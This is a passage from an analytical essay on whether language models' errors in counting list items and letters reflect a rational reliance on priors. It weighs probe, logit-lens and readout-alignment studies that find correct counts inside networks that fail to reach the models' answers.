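Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012). They distinguished the Bayesian framework from the particular models that researchers build with it. A framework, like a programming language, is judged by how useful it is, while each model makes predictions that can fail. They also denied that using such models means believing that people are optimal. The cipher studies, which Griffiths later co-wrote with McCoy, use the framework in a similar way.

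This is a fair defence of the framework, but each model built on it still needs its own support. McCoy and colleagues provide some. They took their measures of probability from GPT-2 and web text, not from the answers they wanted to explain, and their prediction would have failed if GPT-4 had done as well on scrambled sentences as on ordinary ones. But they didn't measure the likelihood separately, so their results can confirm the direction of the effect without establishing whether GPT-4 relied on its prior too much or too little.

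A stricter test would measure the prior and the likelihood separately, then predict the model's answers without adjusting either. The method Cheng and colleagues used on random strings could supply the prior. They also tried it on artificial data with a known prior, but left inputs with real evidence to future work. For deciphering, researchers would also need a prior over messages, which is harder to obtain than one over 26 shifts.

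Another approach is to change the prior and see whether the errors change too. *LinguDistill* (2026) compares a vision-language model with a strengthened language prior to one with a weaker prior. On 50 images of meaningless text, the first model failed on 11 and the second on 4. The first model read "PEAEC" as "peace", as expected. But it also read a handwritten "both" as "6.4", so the extra training seems to have changed more than its preference for common words.

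Researchers can measure the likelihood by using answers that are all about equally common. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) prints scrambled text on the page and measures how much each character a model writes depends on the image. For a cipher, random strings would serve the same purpose. Suppose tests with such strings show that a model reads "l" correctly 98% of the time and misreads "n" as "l" 0.1% of the time. A signal of "owl" then favours "owl" over "own" by 980 to 1.

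The rational account predicts that the model will change "owl" to "own" only when "own" is more than about 980 times as common in the messages it receives. Researchers could test this with pairs of sentences whose ratios range from 10 to 100,000. A model that switched at a ratio of 100 would be relying on its prior too much, and one that still wrote "owl" at 50,000 would be relying on it too little. The test assumes that the model decodes letters in English words as it does in random strings, but Musawi and Lu's results make this doubtful for common ciphers. Reading the signal from the network's activations would avoid that assumption.

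## Correct counts inside the network that do not reach the answer

Several groups have read counts from the activations of language models, and their results are the strongest evidence against the rational account. When a model answers "12" for a list of eleven items, a simple formula can often recover 11 from its internal state. If the formula shows the information available to the model, the model had a reliable count and overrode it without good reason.

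### Reading a count with a linear probe

A transformer stores a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's internal state, which every layer updates by adding to them. After the last layer, a set of weights called the output head turns the last token's state into a score for each possible next token.

A linear probe is a formula that researchers fit to these states without changing the network. To read a count, the probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the results and rounds the total to a whole number. Researchers choose the weights by regression on lists of known length, then test the probe on other lists.

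Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts. In each prompt, they asked how many items were inside a pair of brackets and told the model to reply with a single number. The lists had 3 to 15 items, separated by spaces. They used 20 lists for each combination of length and item type, and the types ranged from common English words to random strings.

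The models went wrong in different ways. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B often gave an even number when the length was odd. OLMo 2 32B gave a few mid-sized numbers too often, especially 11, and nearly all of Llama 3.1 70B's errors on common words were too low. The table compares Qwen 32B's answers on lists of common words with a probe of its last layer:

| Items in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
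|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 85% | 65% | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Probe correct | 98% | 98% | 93% | 85% | 75% | 85% | 88% | 93% |

On lists of eleven items, Qwen 32B's average error was +0.95, which is what it would be if every wrong answer were 12.

Across the seven models, the probes were right on 92–98% of the lists of common words, while the models were right on 30–89%. On the lists that a model got wrong, its probe recovered the true count 85–96% of the time. Probes fitted to shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues also fitted probes to the models' answers. On the lists that the models got wrong, these probes predicted the model's answer 40–76% of the time, so probes recovered the true count from the last layer more reliably than the number the model was about to write.

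### How common the rival answer would have to be

Suppose that the probe's reading is the model's internal signal. For Qwen 32B it is wrong about 8% of the time. Suppose also that its mistakes are always off by one, equally often in either direction. The break-even error rate for such miscounts is 2/(2 + R), where R is how many times as common the rival answer is, so overriding the signal pays only if

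R > 2 × (1 − e) / e = 2 × 0.92 / 0.08 = 23

When the probe reads 11, the model should answer 12 only if lists of 12 are at least 23 times as common as lists of 11 among the questions. In the test, they were equally common. Answering with the probe's reading would have scored 92% on these lists, but the model scored 70%.

Using an average error rate somewhat overstates how common lists of 12 would have to be to justify answering 12, because the probe was at its worst on those lists and misread a quarter of them. If half of those misreadings came out as 11, then the probe read 11 on 12.5% of lists of 12, compared with 85% of lists of 11. Lists of 12 would then need to be only about seven times as common as lists of 11 for the two counts to be equally likely after a reading of 11. But when Ait Hou and colleagues gave Qwen 32B a list of 11 and the first digit of the answer, the model assigned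 89% to "2" as the next digit and 11% to "1". Lists of 12 would have to be about 54 times as common to justify those odds of 8 to 1 after a reading of 11.

Ait Hou and colleagues looked for such a prior in OLMo, whose developers publish its training data. They counted how often each number occurs in a sample of 50,000 documents. Across all list lengths, the correlation between the correct number's frequency and OLMo's accuracy was 0.66. Short lists are easier and small numbers are more common, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. For lists of eight or more items, it was −0.12. They also searched the data used to train OLMo on preferences between pairs of answers, and found no surplus of the number OLMo wrongly favoured.

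The preference grew during later training. The share of OLMo's wrong answers that fell on one mid-sized number rose from 7% in the base model to 28% in the final one. Qwen 32B was 47 points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones before instruction tuning, and the gap grew to 77 points afterwards. Tuning also changes which numbers models pick at random, so web frequencies may be a poor guide to a tuned model's prior. That could explain why the search failed, but it wouldn't make the preference better suited to counting lists.

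### Late layers and the wrong number

Researchers have traced the wrong number in some models to a particular part of the network. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, as it did for every list length tested from 8 to 15. The 3B version settled on 14. In both models, a probe could recover the correct count from every layer with high accuracy.

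Venkatesh then used the logit lens, which applies the output head to states from earlier in the network to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. In the 1B model, the leading number changed from 12 to 8 at one feed-forward block (a part of a layer that processes each token's state separately), 87.5% of the way through the network. Venkatesh concludes that this block overwrites a correct count.

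If the block overwrites a correct count, removing it should restore the correct answer. It didn't in the 1B model, which still answered 8 for a list of ten and changed its answer to 16 for lists of twelve and fifteen. The 3B model did better when Venkatesh replaced the output of a late block with an average, answering correctly for nine and eleven copies but giving 11 for ten and 13 for twelve. Logit lens results also weaken the overwriting explanation. Just before the block in the 1B model, the leading number was 12 for every length tested from 8 to 15, so the output head could not have read the true count there either.

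Ait Hou and colleagues tried a similar repair on Qwen 32B by reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward block. This corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong. Other rescalings of the block raised accuracy on even lengths from 75.5% to 86.5%, but lowered it on odd lengths from 65.3% to 58.1%. The repair barely worked on Gemma 27B, although Gemma makes the same kind of mistake. These blocks therefore don't simply keep a correct count from reaching the output.

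Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly everything. Yet probes on the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers. The logit lens showed that the last layers moved probability away from the correct answer.

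Here a prior comes closer to justifying the behaviour. Suppose a signal with three possible answers is wrong 20% of the time, with its errors evenly spread. When the signal indicates "2", "1" is the better answer only if it is more than eight times as common as "2". A letter that occurs in a word usually occurs only once, so for words and letters chosen at random the ratio might be near that. But people who ask may well have in mind a word with a repeated letter, like "strawberry". This defence doesn't work for Llama 3.2 3B, which gave each of the three numbers about equally often, whatever the true count was.

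### Whose evidence a probe reveals

Defenders of the rational account can reply that the probe's accuracy measures what someone could learn to extract from the internal state, not what the model itself extracts. Researchers fit the probe using the true counts, which the network's later layers never had for this purpose. A short program could extract the count from the prompt without error, but that wouldn't show that the model has a perfect signal. The earlier dispute about evidence recurs here, with the internal state in place of the input. If a solver's evidence is only what it manages to extract, then the relevant signal is what the later layers extract from the state, and the noise may arise during that extraction.

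Ait Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a high probe score doesn't show that the output head reads the same information. Their probe also failed on counts it hadn't seen. When they fitted one to lists of 3 to 10 items, it never gave the right count for lists of 11 to 15, and its average prediction stayed at about 10. In their examples, each common word is a single token, so a probe could do well just by tracking prompt length.

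Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a similar problem with letters. They compared probes with simple predictors that used only features such as a word's length, which letters it contained and which letter the question was about. On counting tasks, probes beat these predictors only when the researchers chose examples on which such shortcuts didn't work. Datta and colleagues used different words for fitting and testing, which stops a probe from memorising words but not from using their length. Some of their 80% may therefore come from informed guessing by the probe.

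*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives more direct evidence for a faulty readout. The output head scores each token by multiplying the internal state by that token's row of weights and adding up the products. If the state changes in a direction at right angles to the row, the score stays the same. Garcia measured the direction in which Qwen3-8B's state moves as the count rises and compared it with the rows for the number tokens. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle, was never above 0.032. Random directions would give nearly the same result.

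Garcia's probe gave the right count for 98.7% of passages in a test with counts from 1 to 9. In a related test, the model's output head, applied to the last token at each layer in turn, picked the right number at most 42% of the time. Garcia then retrained only the output head's rows for the digits 1 to 9. When the model had to choose among these digits, its accuracy rose from 14% to 61%. This means that much of the information reaches the end of the network. When the model could write anything, its accuracy with the retrained rows was 0%. Adjusting the attention weights raised accuracy in free text to 83%.

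Garcia attributes the misalignment to ordinary text, where digits mostly appear in dates, numbered lists and the like, and seldom give a count of things in the preceding text. Training therefore fits the digit rows to those other contexts. Further training on arithmetic left the angle almost unchanged, while training on counting reduced the misalignment. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues) reports the same cause for single-digit counts in six models, and *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in vision-language models.

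These results support the defence, but if we attribute every correct count that fails to reach the answer to readout noise, no error could show that a model overrides a good signal. The readout's accuracy therefore needs a separate measurement, preferably one that uses the network itself to read the count.

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, copied the internal state of one item in a list into a short new prompt, asked the model how many items there were and recorded the probability of each reply. In lists that repeated one word, the ninth item's state led Qwen 2.5 7B to give "9" a probability of 84%. In lists of different words, the items' states became less reliable after the first few items. The sixth item's state produced a probability of 26% for "6" and 43% for "5", and the ninth's produced only 12%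 for "9". But the states of the commas between different words produced probabilities of 90% or more for the right position from the second comma on.

Ait Hou and colleagues' lists had different words and no commas. If Qwen 32B has the same difficulty as its smaller relative, the count may be much less certain in its later layers than in the probe's output. But moving a state to a new prompt could also lose information, and general uncertainty about counts doesn't fit Qwen 32B's perfect score on lists of ten.

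A readout that merged neighbouring counts would fit the results better. Suppose the later layers can't distinguish 11 from 12, or 13 from 14, but can distinguish the first pair from the second. A solver that always chose the even number would be right on every list of 12 or 14 and wrong on every list of 11 or 13, for an average of 50%. Always choosing the odd number would score the same, so even a slight prior in favour of 12 would justify choosing it over 11. Qwen 32B averaged 47.5% over these four lengths. Merged counts would also explain why the repairs fixed some answers and broke others, since any push towards 11 would also affect the lists of 12.

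Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so without a probe by comparing the odds the model gives to 12 over 11 on lists of 11 items and on lists of 12. If the odds are clearly higher on lists of 12, the output distinguishes the two lengths, and the model is overriding a usable signal. If the odds are about the same, the distinction was lost before the output, and the prior is only breaking a tie.

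### Guessing after the signal has failed

Longer sequences are a clearer example of a failed signal. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan asked 205 models to count identical symbols in sequences of increasing length. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627.

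Accuracy stays close to 100% up to this boundary, then typically falls from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the model's capacity, or about five items for a model that can count to 50. Below the boundary, models give 37 or 41 when that is the right answer, with only occasional errors. A rational solver with a good signal would do the same. If the probe is a fair guide to its signal, Qwen 32B failed to do this on lists of eleven words.

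Beyond the boundary, wrong answers that miss by more than ten tend to land on round numbers. These answers resemble the "30" that GPT-4 gave for 29 letters, but the reasoning behind them could be quite different. Suppose a solver knows only that a count is between 80 and 120. In Woodin and colleagues' corpus, 100 is roughly 17 times as common as 99. If 100 is also 17 times as common as each of the other possibilities, answering 100 will be right about 30% of the time, and any other answer will be right less than 2% of the time.

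Even on a test where all 41 lengths are equally common, a solver with no information about the count loses nothing by answering 100, because every length has the same chance of being right. A solver that knew the exact count and still answered 100 would be wrong on 40 of the 41 lengths when it could have been right on all of them. Answering 100 for a sequence of 93 symbols is therefore evidence of a misused prior only if the solver still had a good signal of the count when it answered.

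Internal readouts suggest that the network usually didn't hold the correct count beyond the boundary. Dai and Fan fitted linear readouts to six open-weight models. Below the boundary, readouts from early layers gave the exact count 69–96% of the time, and those from the last layer were 20 to 50 percentage points less accurate. Beyond it, no readout gave the exact count. The earliest readout still rose with the true count, but at most half as fast as below the boundary, and the last layer's readout fell as the true count rose. Some of this weakening may come from applying the readouts outside the range used to fit them, since Ait Hou and colleagues' probe failed in the same situation.

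When Dai and Fan changed the count that a probe can read from the last token's state, the models' answers hardly changed. Shifting the count at every item's position, from the middle layers onwards, did change the answers in three of the six models. A probe on the last token can therefore find a number that the model doesn't use at that point.

When the correct count does not reach the answer, a rational guess should still favour numbers that are common among the questions. The two small Llama models that Venkatesh tested settled on 8 and 14. They share a training recipe and differ in size, so it is hard to see how both numbers could reflect the same sound expectation about lists. OLMo's tendency to answer 11 is also hard to explain as a rational guess. The round numbers in Dai and Fan's results fit a prior much better.

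On long sequences, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 too low, as it would be if it answered 217 for a sequence of 317. This accounted for 32 of its 47 errors past the boundary when it answered in ordinary digits, and 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. The last digit stayed right throughout. A prior for common numbers would not preserve the last digit, so these errors look like slips in tracking the hundreds.

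Dai and Fan tested 77 models on these sequences with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned. On the shorter lists of words, by contrast, asking Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B to write out the items before answering raised their accuracy to between 98% and 100%, for both odd and even lengths.

Dai and Fan's account of chains of thought would explain the difference. A model can attach a written number to "apple" or "door" and find its place again, but a number written beside one of 300 identical symbols doesn't show which symbol it belongs to. For lists too long to count in one go, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, propose splitting the list into smaller parts that the model counts separately,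 so that each count stays within the range where its signal is reliable.
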